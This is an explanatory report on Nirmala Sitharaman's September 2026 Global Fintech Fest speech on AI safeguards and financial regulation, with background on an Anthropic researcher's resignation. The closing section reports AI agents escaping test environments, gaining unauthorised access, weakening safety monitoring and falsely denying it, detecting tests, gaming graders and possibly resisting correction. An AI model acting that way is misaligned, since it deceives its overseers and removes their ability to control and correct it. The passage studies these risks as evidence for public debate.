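# Nirmala Sitharaman's speech on AI safeguards at the Global Fintech Fest 2026

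## The Global Fintech Fest and who regulates Indian finance

The Global Fintech Fest (GFF) is a yearly conference in Mumbai on financial technology, or fintech, which is the use of software to deliver payments, loans, insurance and investments. It began in 2020, and its seventh edition ran from 8 to 11 September 2026. On the last day, India's Finance Minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told the conference that artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up financial decisions but also lets fraud and cyberattacks spread faster, and that people and institutions must remain responsible for its decisions, as The Hitavada reported in *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026). The Prime Minister, the central bank governor and the head of the securities regulator had spoken there earlier in the week.

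### The Fest and its theme

The Payments Council of India and the Fintech Convergence Council, which represent the industry, organise the Fest with the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's main retail payment systems. The government factsheet *7th Global Fintech Fest 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) lists eight public supporters. Four belong to the government proper: the Department of Financial Services in Sitharaman's own ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, a technology division of the Ministry of External Affairs, and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The other four are regulators: the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the pension regulator, and the authority for India's international financial centres.

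The firms that put on the event share the stage with the authorities that supervise many of them, and the Fest is partly a trade fair and partly a place to announce policy. On 10 September, for instance, the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, used his keynote, *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance* (2026), to recognise a second self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for fintech firms, the United FinTech Forum. An SRO is an industry body, recognised by a regulator, that sets and enforces standards for its members. The RBI had recognised the first at the Fest two years earlier.

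The three technologies in the 2026 theme were agentic AI, tokenisation and quantum. Agentic AI systems can take actions as well as answer questions. The Press Information Bureau said agentic AI lets financial systems "sense, decide, and act in real time within strong governance frameworks". The technology does not itself provide that governance, and most of what officials told the Fest about AI concerned how to provide it.

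Tokenisation turns an asset such as a bond into a digital unit that software can divide and transfer. A saver could then own a small slice of a bond, and the payment and the transfer of ownership could happen at the same moment. Malhotra unveiled such a scheme for corporate bonds, run jointly with SEBI, in which buyers settle in the RBI's own digital currency. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. They could help banks model risk better, but they could also break the encryption that now protects banks' messages, so the theme also included new "quantum-safe" codes.

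### What runs on these systems

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's system for instant payments between bank accounts, best shows what is at stake. A customer scans a shop's printed QR code with a phone, enters an amount and a PIN, and the money moves between their bank accounts within seconds. The customer and the shop can use different banks and apps. *Emerging Technologies in Finance* (2026), a keynote that Rohit Jain gave at the Fest as a deputy governor of the RBI, attributes UPI's reach to that design choice, since closed networks would have kept users of different banks and apps from paying each other. Malhotra illustrated the result with a street florist who displays a QR code.

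Official Indian figures use lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so a lakh crore is a trillion. UPI carried 24,509 million transactions in August 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, or about 790 million a day and 9,000 a second. In July it carried slightly fewer, 2,365.8 crore (23.7 billion), worth ₹29.88 lakh crore (₹29.88 trillion), or about ₹1,260 per payment on average. The bureau counts 741 banks on the system and says it handles nearly half of the world's real-time digital transactions.

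At 9,000 payments a second, nobody can check each one before it goes through, so software has to do it. NPCI already uses machine learning to monitor UPI for fraud. Any demand for people to stay in charge of AI in Indian payments can therefore mean that they set the limits, monitor the results, handle the exceptions and answer for the losses, but not that they approve each decision.

### Three terms

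An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with limited human intervention. For example, a chatbot can explain how to pay a monthly electricity bill, while an agent can open the supplier's page, read the amount and pay it from the customer's account. If the agent misreads the bill, the wrong amount may leave the account before the customer can correct it.

Banks are already considering what they would need to know before giving an AI agent access to an account. At the Fest, Challa Sreenivasulu Setty, chairman of State Bank of India, proposed "know your agent" checks, a play on the "know your customer" checks that banks make on people. Business Today's *Agentic AI in Banking* (2026) lists their parts: identity, authentication, consent, transaction limits and revocation. In the case of the electricity bill, the bank would need proof of whose agent it is and evidence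 that the customer agreed. It would also need a limit on what the agent may spend and a way for the customer to withdraw permission. Setty also wanted an audit trail for every AI-led action.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The newest paid version of a popular chatbot usually runs on one. Newer models constantly overtake older ones, so a model that was at the frontier last year is ordinary now. Very few companies can build frontier models, so banks that want the best are likely to end up with the same few suppliers.

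That leads to systemic risk, the risk that a failure spreads and disrupts the financial system as a whole. If the payment network used by every shop in a market goes down, the whole market stops trading, however well each shopkeeper has run the business. Jain described a similar risk with AI. Financial institutions may come to depend on a small number of cloud companies and model providers, often with overlapping data, and an error at one shared supplier could then reach many institutions at once. A bank that checks its own AI carefully may still miss this risk, because it comes from the suppliers and data the bank shares with its competitors.

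### Who regulates what

Sitharaman heads the Ministry of Finance, which prepares the national budget, drafts financial legislation and, through its Department of Financial Services, is responsible for state-owned banks. She also chairs the Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC), where the financial regulators coordinate. She does not supervise individual banks or brokers. Demands she makes in a speech carry political weight, but they bind firms only if Parliament or a regulator turns them into rules.

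The RBI, India's central bank, regulates most of the firms at the Fest. It issues the currency, sets the main interest rate, and supervises banks, lenders and payments. Malhotra summed up its philosophy as "same activity, same risk, same regulatory treatment", whoever carries out the activity. In practice, the RBI regulates new and small ventures lightly and steps in when an activity grows large enough to threaten the financial system or when customers need protection.

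SEBI regulates securities markets, covering stock exchanges, brokers, mutual funds and publicly traded companies. It was set up in April 1988 with a mandate to regulate, develop and protect that market, as its chairman recalled in the Lokmat Times' *SEBI Chief calls for vision-led regulations as markets face global volatility*. Insurance and pensions have their own regulators.

A regulated entity is a firm that one of these bodies supervises. This matters for AI because many fintech companies are not regulated entities. They write the app or supply the model while a bank holds the licence. Malhotra thought it right that many fintechs stay outside the rules on banks' financial soundness, which would crush a young company. But he added that a firm whose failure could disturb the financial system takes on duties beyond its own balance sheet and becomes "too significant to be careless". He did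 not say how large a firm must be for that to happen.

Three other authorities cut across the whole economy, finance included:

- The Competition Commission of India acts against cartels and against companies that abuse a dominant position, and it reviews mergers. If a handful of AI suppliers came to control what banks can buy and on what terms, the complaint would go there.
- The Data Protection Board of India enforces the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It can inquire into leaks and misuse of personal data, and it can fine the organisation responsible.
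- CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, is the national agency for cybersecurity incidents. It collects reports of attacks, sends out warnings about software flaws and coordinates the response.

A made-up case shows how these roles overlap. A bank buys an AI system from an outside company to decide on loans. Intruders get in through the supplier's software, copy customers' income records and alter the model so that it rejects good borrowers. The RBI would ask why the bank failed to notice. CERT-In would deal with the break-in and the Data Protection Board with the stolen records. If the bank were publicly listed, SEBI would ask what it had told investors. The supplier may be outside the authority of all the financial regulators.

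### What other officials said

Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the Fest on 8 September, his third appearance there in three years. His summary of the address on the website PMINDIA (2026) lists ambitions to take UPI to more countries, extend fintech from payments into credit, insurance and pensions, and harness all three technologies of the theme. He also asked for "top-notch cyber security and ethical data protection" and a stronger consumer protection index for fintech. In the summary, he presents AI as something to use and gives no warning about AI as such.

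The regulators were more guarded. Jain, speaking on 9 September, had three worries about new technology in finance: speed, concentration and opacity. On speed, he argued that automated systems act faster than people can respond, so institutions cannot rely on preventing every error and must also be able to catch and contain those that happen. On opacity, he said that a bank "may outsource the computation, but it cannot outsource the consequence". He also wanted stricter expectations where the stakes are higher, with far more scrutiny for a tool that approves loans by itself than for one that summarises an internal document. Sitharaman said something very similar at the same conference two days later.

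Malhotra spent less time on the dangers of AI. His keynote was mostly about financial inclusion and trust, with one paragraph reminding the audience of AI risks he had listed at a banking conference in August. The list includes opacity, bias, the exclusion of some customers, cybersecurity, data privacy, the erosion of human judgement, and "concentration and herding". Herding means that many firms follow similar signals and all buy, sell or stop lending at the same moment. He did not rank or quantify these risks. He said the RBI's current work included a comprehensive framework for governing AI in the financial sector.

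Tuhin Kanta Pandey, the chairman of SEBI, spoke on the same day as Malhotra. He said that innovation must grow without risk growing at the same pace, according to the SEBI press release reproduced in TaxGuru's *SEBI Chairman Addresses Global Fintech Fest 2026* (2026). He wants SEBI itself to use AI for "predictive supervision", meaning detecting trouble before it breaks out. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026) reported his main caution, which was that agentic AI could change how India's securities markets work and that the regulators' biggest challenge will be ensuring that its large-scale use leaves no gap in accountability. He had already said on 19 August that the firms SEBI regulates remain responsible for the AI tools they use, as the news agency IANS reported in *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026).

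The most urgent of the earlier warnings came from V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's Chief Economic Adviser, at a different fintech festival in New Delhi on 7 August. He expected AI to help firms judge creditworthiness better and spot financial stress sooner. But he said people seldom attend to risks until they become real, and he doubted that finance would have "the luxury of time" to respond afterwards. He based this doubt on a run of recent cases in which AI agents had acted autonomously, according to IANS's *CEA Nageswaran urges proactive AI safeguards in financial sector amid rising adoption* (2026). He was also sceptical about the rewards. The Free Press Journal's *India Must Prioritise AI Safety In Finance Sector Before Risks Emerge* quotes him as saying that a proper comparison of costs and benefits would be possible only when the "financial market bubble in AI deflates". Nageswaran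 works in Sitharaman's ministry, so his speech is better evidence of her advisers' thinking that summer than of independent agreement with her.

Others shared Sitharaman's concern about accountability. On the day of her speech, another RBI deputy governor, Shirish Chandra Murmu, said that digital finance had entered a phase in which trust, resilience, customer protection and accountability must come first, as IANS reported in *India's fintech growth must be matched by resilience and accountability* (2026). The RBI officials kept to risks that a bank supervisor would recognise, and neither Malhotra nor Jain raised the possibility that AI might escape human control. Nageswaran's remark about autonomous agents came closer to that concern. Sitharaman went further, asking an audience of payment companies and bankers to consider a researcher's fear that self-improving AI could end up killing people.

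## What Sitharaman said on 11 September 2026

Neither the Finance Ministry nor the Press Information Bureau appears to have published a text or video of Sitharaman's speech, so any account of it has to rely on press reports. The RBI did publish Malhotra's keynote from the day before on its website. The fullest report of Sitharaman's speech is Business Standard's *FM calls for AI safeguards to keep pace with rapid technology evolution* (2026). The Hitavada adds passages on appeals, tax and Indian companies abroad. Prokerala's *FM Sitharaman urges RBI to 'sharpen capability' of digital Rupee platform* (2026), which reproduces an IANS report, adds her remarks on gaps between regulators. Where these accounts overlap, they agree closely, often word for word. This makes the quotations fairly trustworthy, although the reporters could have worked from a single handout.

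### One speech, several headlines

Sitharaman seems to have opened the speech by defending India's young people. She dismissed doubts that India was getting a "demographic dividend", the faster economic growth that comes from having a large share of the population of working age. She cited the Fest itself as evidence of energy and ambition, putting the number of organisations there at about 8,000, according to Prokerala's *Young India has moved beyond cynicism, building tomorrow's enterprises* (2026). By her figures, 43 per cent of participants were technology-related entities, 25 per cent financial institutions, 20 per cent fintech firms and 12 per cent support services.

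She called the doubters "naraz foofa jis". A foofa ji is the husband of one's father's sister, a stock figure in Indian jokes who takes offence at every family wedding. Rediff's *Sitharaman Slams 'Naraz Foofa Jis' Questioning India's Growth* (2026) led with this jibe, as did one of two stories in Amar Ujala.

Other outlets led with different parts of the speech. Syed (2026), in *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections* in the Deccan Chronicle, put politics first, as did the Hindi news site Prabhasakshi (2026), under a headline about AI threatening both democracy and the financial system. Raj (2026), in *Nirmala Sitharaman AI double-edged sword* in Business Standard's Hindi edition, led with the danger of AI getting out of control. The two longest accounts, in Business Standard and The Hitavada, both put AI safeguards first, so they may make the AI passages look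 like a larger part of the speech than they were.

### Fraud, attacks and elections

Sitharaman called AI a "double-edged sword". Banks can use it to detect fraud, but attackers can use it to automate "larger, more sophisticated cyber attacks", Business Standard quoted her as saying. In a hypothetical example, a bank's software might learn a customer's habits from past payments and flag a large transfer to an unknown account at three in the morning. A criminal's software might send thousands of customers slightly different messages, track which ones get replies and write more like those.

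She concluded that safeguards must develop as quickly as the risks, and that technology can help repair the weaknesses it creates. The metaphor does not show which side gains more when both use AI. Neither The Hitavada nor Prokerala reports that she cited any figure for fraud losses or any particular attack. Her conclusion does not really depend on such evidence, because if attackers keep improving their tools, a bank that stops updating its own will fall behind, whichever side was ahead at the start.

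Syed reports that she was also alarmed by the rapid development of AI agents and of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own. She saw risks ranging from cyberattacks to the manipulation of public opinion and interference in elections. Prabhasakshi adds that the danger lay in using such models at a "micro" level, which probably means tailoring messages to small groups or individual voters, although the site's summary does not explain the term.

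Newspapers differ on how strong this warning was. Prabhasakshi reports her as saying that AI can influence public opinion and democratic processes. In the Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi, the headline of Rajesh (2026) has her saying that AI could even change the result of an election, a much stronger claim. The Hitavada doesn't mention elections. Whatever her exact words, this was the part of the speech furthest from the responsibilities of her office. She went on to ask financial regulators, competition authorities, data protection authorities and cybersecurity agencies to coordinate, and none of these runs elections.

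### The questions to the AI industry

Sitharaman then discussed the companies that build the most capable models. A researcher had recently resigned from one of them with a public warning, and she asked whether there was "a case to examine that warning closely" or whether people should simply assume it was overstated. She said she raised the matter to stress the accountability of institutions and did not want to cause alarm.

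The reports differ on how Sitharaman identified the researcher's employer. The Hitavada refers to "an Anthropic researcher", meaning the American company that makes the Claude models. Business Standard describes the employer only as one of the world's leading AI laboratories, in a paragraph that could be either the newspaper's background or a paraphrase of the speech. Neither quotes her directly on this, so she may not have named the company, and The Hitavada may have added the name for its readers. The Hitavada also writes that the researcher feared self-improving AI "will end up killing humans". That wording is the newspaper's, and no report quotes Sitharaman using it.

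Sitharaman then asked the industry three questions. Who would stand up and reassure the public? Who would demonstrate that safeguards were keeping pace with the speed of development? And where was the "structured collective effort" to give credible and transparent answers? The second question is the most demanding, because a company could reassure the public with a press release, but to demonstrate that safeguards are keeping pace it would need evidence that outsiders can check.

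She justified putting these questions by pointing to who bears the risk. Unless safeguards arrive quickly and keep being updated, she said, "the question of AI going rogue is left for society at large to answer". She called this "an unsustainable distribution of risk". An AI system is usually said to go rogue when it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it. The companies decide how fast to develop their models and collect the revenue. If a model then causes serious harm, much of the damage falls on people who had no part in the decision and no share of the money. Economists call such a cost an externality, such as the harm to downstream villages when a factory pollutes the river they use.

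Even someone who thinks the researcher is wrong and a catastrophe is very unlikely can accept the argument that the company creating the risk should have to show that it is small. But the argument depends on the risk being more than negligible, and Sitharaman did not offer an estimate or say what evidence would satisfy her. Someone could examine the warning closely, as she asked, and still find it exaggerated.

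Most people in the audience worked for companies that buy AI models or build products on top of them, and few could have answered for a laboratory in California. Others were already responding elsewhere. Headlines on Business Standard's page that day reported that Donald Trump had brushed aside warnings of human extinction and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told staff the company was open to slowing its most advanced work.

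### What she wanted inside banks

Sitharaman was more specific about finance, where she wanted "built-in checks, human oversight, and circuit breakers that protect the system". A built-in check is part of the software, such as a cap on how much an AI agent can pay without asking the customer. Human oversight means that people can review, override or stop what an AI system does. A circuit breaker automatically halts activity that crosses a set limit, for example when a system starts refusing ten times as many payments as usual. Business Standard does not report any thresholds or who would set them.

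She also warned regulators, boards and senior managers against leaving AI to their technology teams. In her view they need to know four things:

- where the institution is using AI
- which decisions it influences
- what data it relies on
- what could go wrong if it fails

These demands are modest, but a bank might still struggle to meet them. Suppose a bank uses AI to freeze accounts suspected of fraud. The head of technology will know how often the software is correct in tests. The board would also need to know that a false alarm can leave a family without money for food over a weekend, and that the software was trained on records in which some kinds of customer hardly appear. Somebody then has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each fraud prevented, which is a judgement about customers and losses that engineers have no special authority to make.

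Sitharaman also said, according to The Hitavada, that an AI decision that could seriously harm someone calls for more "review, explanation and appeal" than a trivial one. In the case of the frozen account, review would mean that an employee checks the decision. Explanation would mean that the customer learns the reason for it, and appeal would mean that the customer can ask someone with the power to reverse it to reconsider. These safeguards can conflict with the fight against fraud. A precise explanation of why the software froze an account would help an honest customer resolve the problem, but it would also teach a criminal what to avoid next time. None of the reports mentions her discussing this conflict.

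Sitharaman said higher-risk uses should get more scrutiny, both before a firm puts them into service and for as long as they are in use. A single check at the start is a poor guarantee, because suppliers update their models, and customers and criminals change their behaviour. In the reported passages, she did not list the higher-risk uses. Without such a list, each firm can decide for itself that its system is lower-risk.

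The most widely quoted sentence of the speech was "AI may assist judgement, but responsibility must remain human and institutional." If responsibility were only human, a bank could blame the clerk who clicked "approve" on the software's advice. Because it is also institutional, the bank itself has to answer for choosing the system and for how it set up the clerk's job.

### Regulators and the gaps between them

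According to Prokerala, Sitharaman told the four groups of authorities that they need a "clear understanding of their respective responsibilities" and a reliable way to coordinate. She added that a financial activity should not escape oversight just because it sits on the boundary between two sectors, or because a technology platform delivers it rather than a conventional financial institution.

Many fintech companies sit on that boundary, and Malhotra had just defended leaving many of them outside the rules on banks' financial soundness. The two positions are compatible if "appropriate oversight" can mean lighter supervision than banks receive, or supervision of the fintech company through its partner bank. Sitharaman did not say which she meant.

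As chair of the FSDC, she was unusually well placed to act on this request. The council took up AI at its meeting on 23 October, according to Business Standard's *FSDC flags AI boom, rising global bond yields as financial stability risks* (2026).

She also said that she had discussed with the RBI whether some regulatory approach could deal with emerging AI risks without stifling innovation. She mentioned no other work on AI rules, and Business Standard reports no answer from the RBI.

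### The risk of staying out

Sitharaman also warned of the risks of not adopting AI, though much of the speech could be read as a case for caution. Institutions that keep relying entirely on old systems could become less capable, lose competitiveness or "eventually fade out", in Business Standard's paraphrase. The comparison of AI to a double-edged sword leads to the same conclusion. If criminals use AI whatever the banks do, a bank that refuses it still faces their attacks but cannot use AI to defend itself.

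She then said that the real choice for institutions was not between adopting AI and avoiding it. Business Standard quotes her as saying it was "between responsible adoption and well-managed adoption". The wording is odd, because a bank's adoption can be both, and it is hard to see how it could be one without the other.

The Hitavada paraphrases the same pair, so a slip by a single reporter is unlikely to explain it. Either Sitharaman said it, or the two newspapers drew on the same text or agency copy. She probably meant to contrast responsible adoption with careless or badly managed adoption. That reading fits the next part of Business Standard's report, where she asks institutions to work out where AI creates value, where it poses material risks and what safeguards each use requires. Only a recording or an official text could settle what she said.

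Sitharaman also said that efficiency and safety should not compete, and that "good institutional design must make them mutually reinforcing". Sometimes they do reinforce each other. People use instant payments more readily when they trust that their money is safe, and greater use lowers the cost per payment. But safeguards can also reduce efficiency. A human review of a loan decision takes time and money, and a circuit breaker that trips by mistake stops legitimate payments. Good design can reduce these problems but not eliminate them, so someone still has to decide how much delay a given level of safety is worth.

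### The digital rupee, tax and a platform for firms abroad

The rest of the speech had less to do with AI. Sitharaman urged the RBI to "sharpen capability with digital rupee", the electronic currency that the central bank issues. She wanted progress on both the wholesale version, for payments between financial institutions, and the retail version, for the public. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Sitharaman Urges RBI To Sharpen Digital Rupee Capabilities Amid Tokenisation Push* (2026), her reason was that a pilot of India's first tokenised corporate bond had just shown that, with a central bank currency, the bond and the money for it can change hands at the same moment. In an ordinary sale, the seller may deliver the bond first and then find that the buyer cannot pay.

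Her longest proposal outside AI safeguards was for a "federated industry platform". AI, fintech and digital platforms operate across borders, she said, while laws on data, licensing, cybersecurity, taxation, consumer protection and financial regulation remain largely national. An Indian company that wants to sell a payment app in five countries may therefore need five licences and have to follow five sets of rules on where it stores customers' data. Sitharaman said companies had to make dealing with such rules part of their growth strategy.

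The Hitavada says the platform could represent Indian companies to foreign governments and regulators, identify where countries could make their standards work together, and let members share good practice on cybersecurity and data. The platform could also help members through foreign licensing and help them earn money from their intellectual property abroad, find partners and enter new markets. "Federated" normally means the members keep their independence and act together only for agreed purposes. The newspaper says she proposed "considering" such a platform, and does not report who would set it up, run it or pay for it.

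The reports disagree about who the platform is for. The Hitavada says it would give a collective voice to India's "broader technology sector", while Amar Ujala, which describes the speech as the Fest's closing address, says it is for the fintech sector. A platform for fintech firms alone would draw on much the same companies as the two RBI-recognised SROs. According to Prabhasakshi, Sitharaman welcomed the RBI's recognition of an SRO. An SRO enforces standards, but the functions The Hitavada lists for the platform are all member services or advocacy, and none would let it discipline a member with unsafe AI.

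Sitharaman said that technology companies must pay tax in the countries where they make their profits. The Hitavada quotes her as saying, "It cannot be that a company pays in one place and nowhere else." As worded, the demand covers both foreign companies that earn money in India and Indian companies that expand abroad.

### Requests and commitments

Sitharaman spent most of the speech describing the world or calling for action. The table lists her requests and the bodies that could make each one mandatory.

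| Whom she addressed | What she asked for | Who could make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| The global AI industry | Reassure the public, and demonstrate that safeguards keep pace with development | Governments, by law; India's financial regulators do not supervise AI laboratories |
| Boards and senior managers | Understand where and how their institution uses AI, and scrutinise higher-risk uses more closely | The RBI, SEBI and the other financial regulators, for the firms they supervise |
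| Regulators and other authorities | Understand AI's uses and failures, know who is responsible for what, and coordinate | Parliament and the government; the FSDC can arrange coordination among financial regulators |
| The RBI | Develop the digital rupee further | The RBI itself |
| Indian technology companies | Consider a joint platform for their work abroad | Nobody, since she presented it as an idea to consider |
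| Technology companies in general | Pay tax where they make their profits | Tax authorities, under national laws and treaties |

The accounts in Business Standard, The Hitavada and Prokerala mention no bill, deadline or budget for any of the AI safeguards. The RBI's comprehensive AI framework, which Malhotra had mentioned the day before, was more concrete than anything on AI in the reports of Sitharaman's speech.

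A request from a Finance Minister can still have effects without a new law. At the previous year's Fest, K. Rajaraman, who chairs the authority for India's international financial centres, said that his agency was streamlining its customer identity checks following Sitharaman's directions. Rediff (2025) reported that he expected to issue guidelines by November 2025 on video checks for Indians living abroad. That request concerned one procedure, and one regulator could carry it out. A guideline requiring safeguards to keep pace with AI would be much harder to write.

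### What was new since 2025

Sitharaman had been making some of her 2026 points for more than a year. In June 2025 she asked fintech firms for solutions to "digital arrests", frauds in which criminals pose as police on a video call and keep victims at home until they pay. According to The Week's *Sitharaman ask fintechs to find solutions to prevent digital arrests cyber frauds* (2025), she named deepfakes as another major threat. A deepfake is a realistic but false video, image or voice recording of a person, made with AI.

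She returned to the subject at the Fest in October 2025, when she said she had seen several deepfake videos of herself. Asia Insurance Post's *Sitharaman asks fintechs to strengthen risk management to check AI misuse* (2025) reported that she spoke of AI's "darker side" and said criminals could use the tools of innovation for deception and fraud. She made the same point in 2026 when she called AI a double-edged sword.

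Her remarks on regulation in September 2025 were milder. Launching a report on AI and economic growth, she said rules should foster innovation for the common good, not stifle it, according to The Pioneer's *Regulations should foster innovations for common good, not wipe them out* (2025). Vision IAS's *In AI world, regulation must keep pace with tech* (2025) reports that she wanted regulation to keep up with the technology and favoured a "soft-touch" approach. The worries in that summary are about jobs and workers without the right skills. A month later, she compared responsible regulation to a seatbelt that lets a driver accelerate safely, not a brake, according to IANS's *I've seen several deepfake videos of myself, time to boost cyber defences*.

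The largest change from 2025 was her warning that AI itself might go rogue and her charge that companies were leaving society to deal with the consequences. In the reports of her 2025 speeches, the harm comes from criminals who misuse AI or from employers who need fewer workers. She had mostly asked Indian fintech firms to manage their risks and invent defences, but in 2026 she also asked the world's AI companies to account for themselves. The reports of the earlier speeches also do not include her demands for circuit breakers, for boards that understand their own AI and for a customer's chance to appeal.

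Her view of regulation had changed much less. The main reports of the 2026 speech do not use the phrase "soft-touch", but the approach she was discussing with the RBI was still meant to deal with the risks without stifling innovation.

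## The Anthropic resignation she cited

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, the day the Fest opened in Mumbai. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from vast amounts of data. In the first of seven posts on X, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Business Standard quoted the same words as background to Sitharaman's speech, so she was almost certainly referring to his warning.

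By 13 September the post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That was about 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, when he made a similar complaint.

### Coxon's reasons and the companies' replies

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understand those stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect any rival who wins to be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he told the Wall Street Journal that he found its efforts earnest (interview republished by To Vima). But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across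 a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together.

He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected it to happen later because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". No single breakthrough had frightened him, but he told TIME, in an interview carried in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that things were speeding up and were "not under control". Sitharaman was therefore asking her audience to examine a well-placed employee's forecast rather than a leaked document.

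His job gave him a close view of how fast models were improving, but he was not a safety researcher and was new to Anthropic. He told Axios he had worked there for four months, while TechSpot says he moved there in July, which would make it about two. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo.

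Before Sitharaman asked who in the industry would reassure the public, Anthropic's press office had tried to do so, but two of the company's senior researchers had been much less reassuring. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". He was talking about future systems, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month noted that he judged current models low-risk. His colleague Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for the company, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

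### How an AI system might improve itself

Researchers call the process Coxon fears recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes it as a hypothetical future AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically. It would probably involve a succession of models, each helping to build the next:

1. A company sets its best model to do the work of AI researchers, which means proposing changes to the training method, writing the code and running the experiments.
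2. Some of the changes work, and the next model is better at AI research than the one that helped to build it.
3. The new model finds further improvements sooner, so the wait for each new generation gets shorter.
4. People can no longer check most of the work, and they increasingly depend on the AI's own account of what it did.

Nothing so far requires the AI to be hostile, but the danger comes if one of these models has picked up a goal its makers did not intend. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to a human or automated grader, so a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task properly. Marks wrote that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Staying switched on and having more computing power would help a system reach almost any goal, so a capable model with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Coxon told the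 Wall Street Journal he feared that self-improving systems could advance far enough to refuse commands.

Tests are meant to catch such a model before it helps to build its successor. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model can recognise a test, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

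The process could also stall. A model that thinks of ideas ten times faster than a person still has to wait for experiments, which need chips, electricity and time. The easy improvements may also run out. And the company could keep people from losing track of the work in the fourth step by stopping to check each generation before starting the next. Coxon answers that a company in a race can't stop, so his warning depends as much on that claim about competition as on his technical claims.

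### Examining the warning or discounting it

Some of what he described had already happened on a small scale. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

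These cases make it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many times the agents ran, and the published cases include only those that somebody caught.

Concern is widespread among people who know the technology, but none of them has measured the risk, so any probability they give is an opinion. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools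 for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro objects mostly to the deadline. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That would require dangerous capabilities to emerge, someone to deploy them, and the deployed systems to defeat every safeguard and kill everyone, all before 2030. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) argues that each step needs separate evidence, and that an AI's part in a cyberattack cannot establish the odds of extinction. He still thinks the risk deserves investigation, and he insists on keeping the word "could", which The Hitavada's paraphrase had dropped.

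Other critics went further. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the claim "absolutely preposterous" and attributes Coxon's belief to the atmosphere inside the laboratories. That does not show the belief is mistaken, though a shared culture could well lead insiders into the same mistake. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a better reason for doubt in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Three years later it had not happened, and anyone who gives a date now should have to explain what has changed.

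Many sceptics also suspect that the warnings are marketing, since saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. That suspicion is more plausible for executives with shares to sell than for Coxon, who gave up his. It also fits badly with Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan, which would be unusual marketing before a stock market listing. Sceptics did find signs that the publicity was planned. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the first post appeared, paddo notes. But it is normal to arrange publicity for a warning in advance, and doing so has no bearing on whether the warning is correct.

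President Donald Trump's rejection of the warnings that week was in line with existing policy. To Vima reported that his administration had already chosen a light-touch approach to AI, hoping to maximize its economic benefit, and that there were no federal AI regulations. His dismissal is good evidence of what the American government was likely to do that autumn, but weak evidence about the risk itself.

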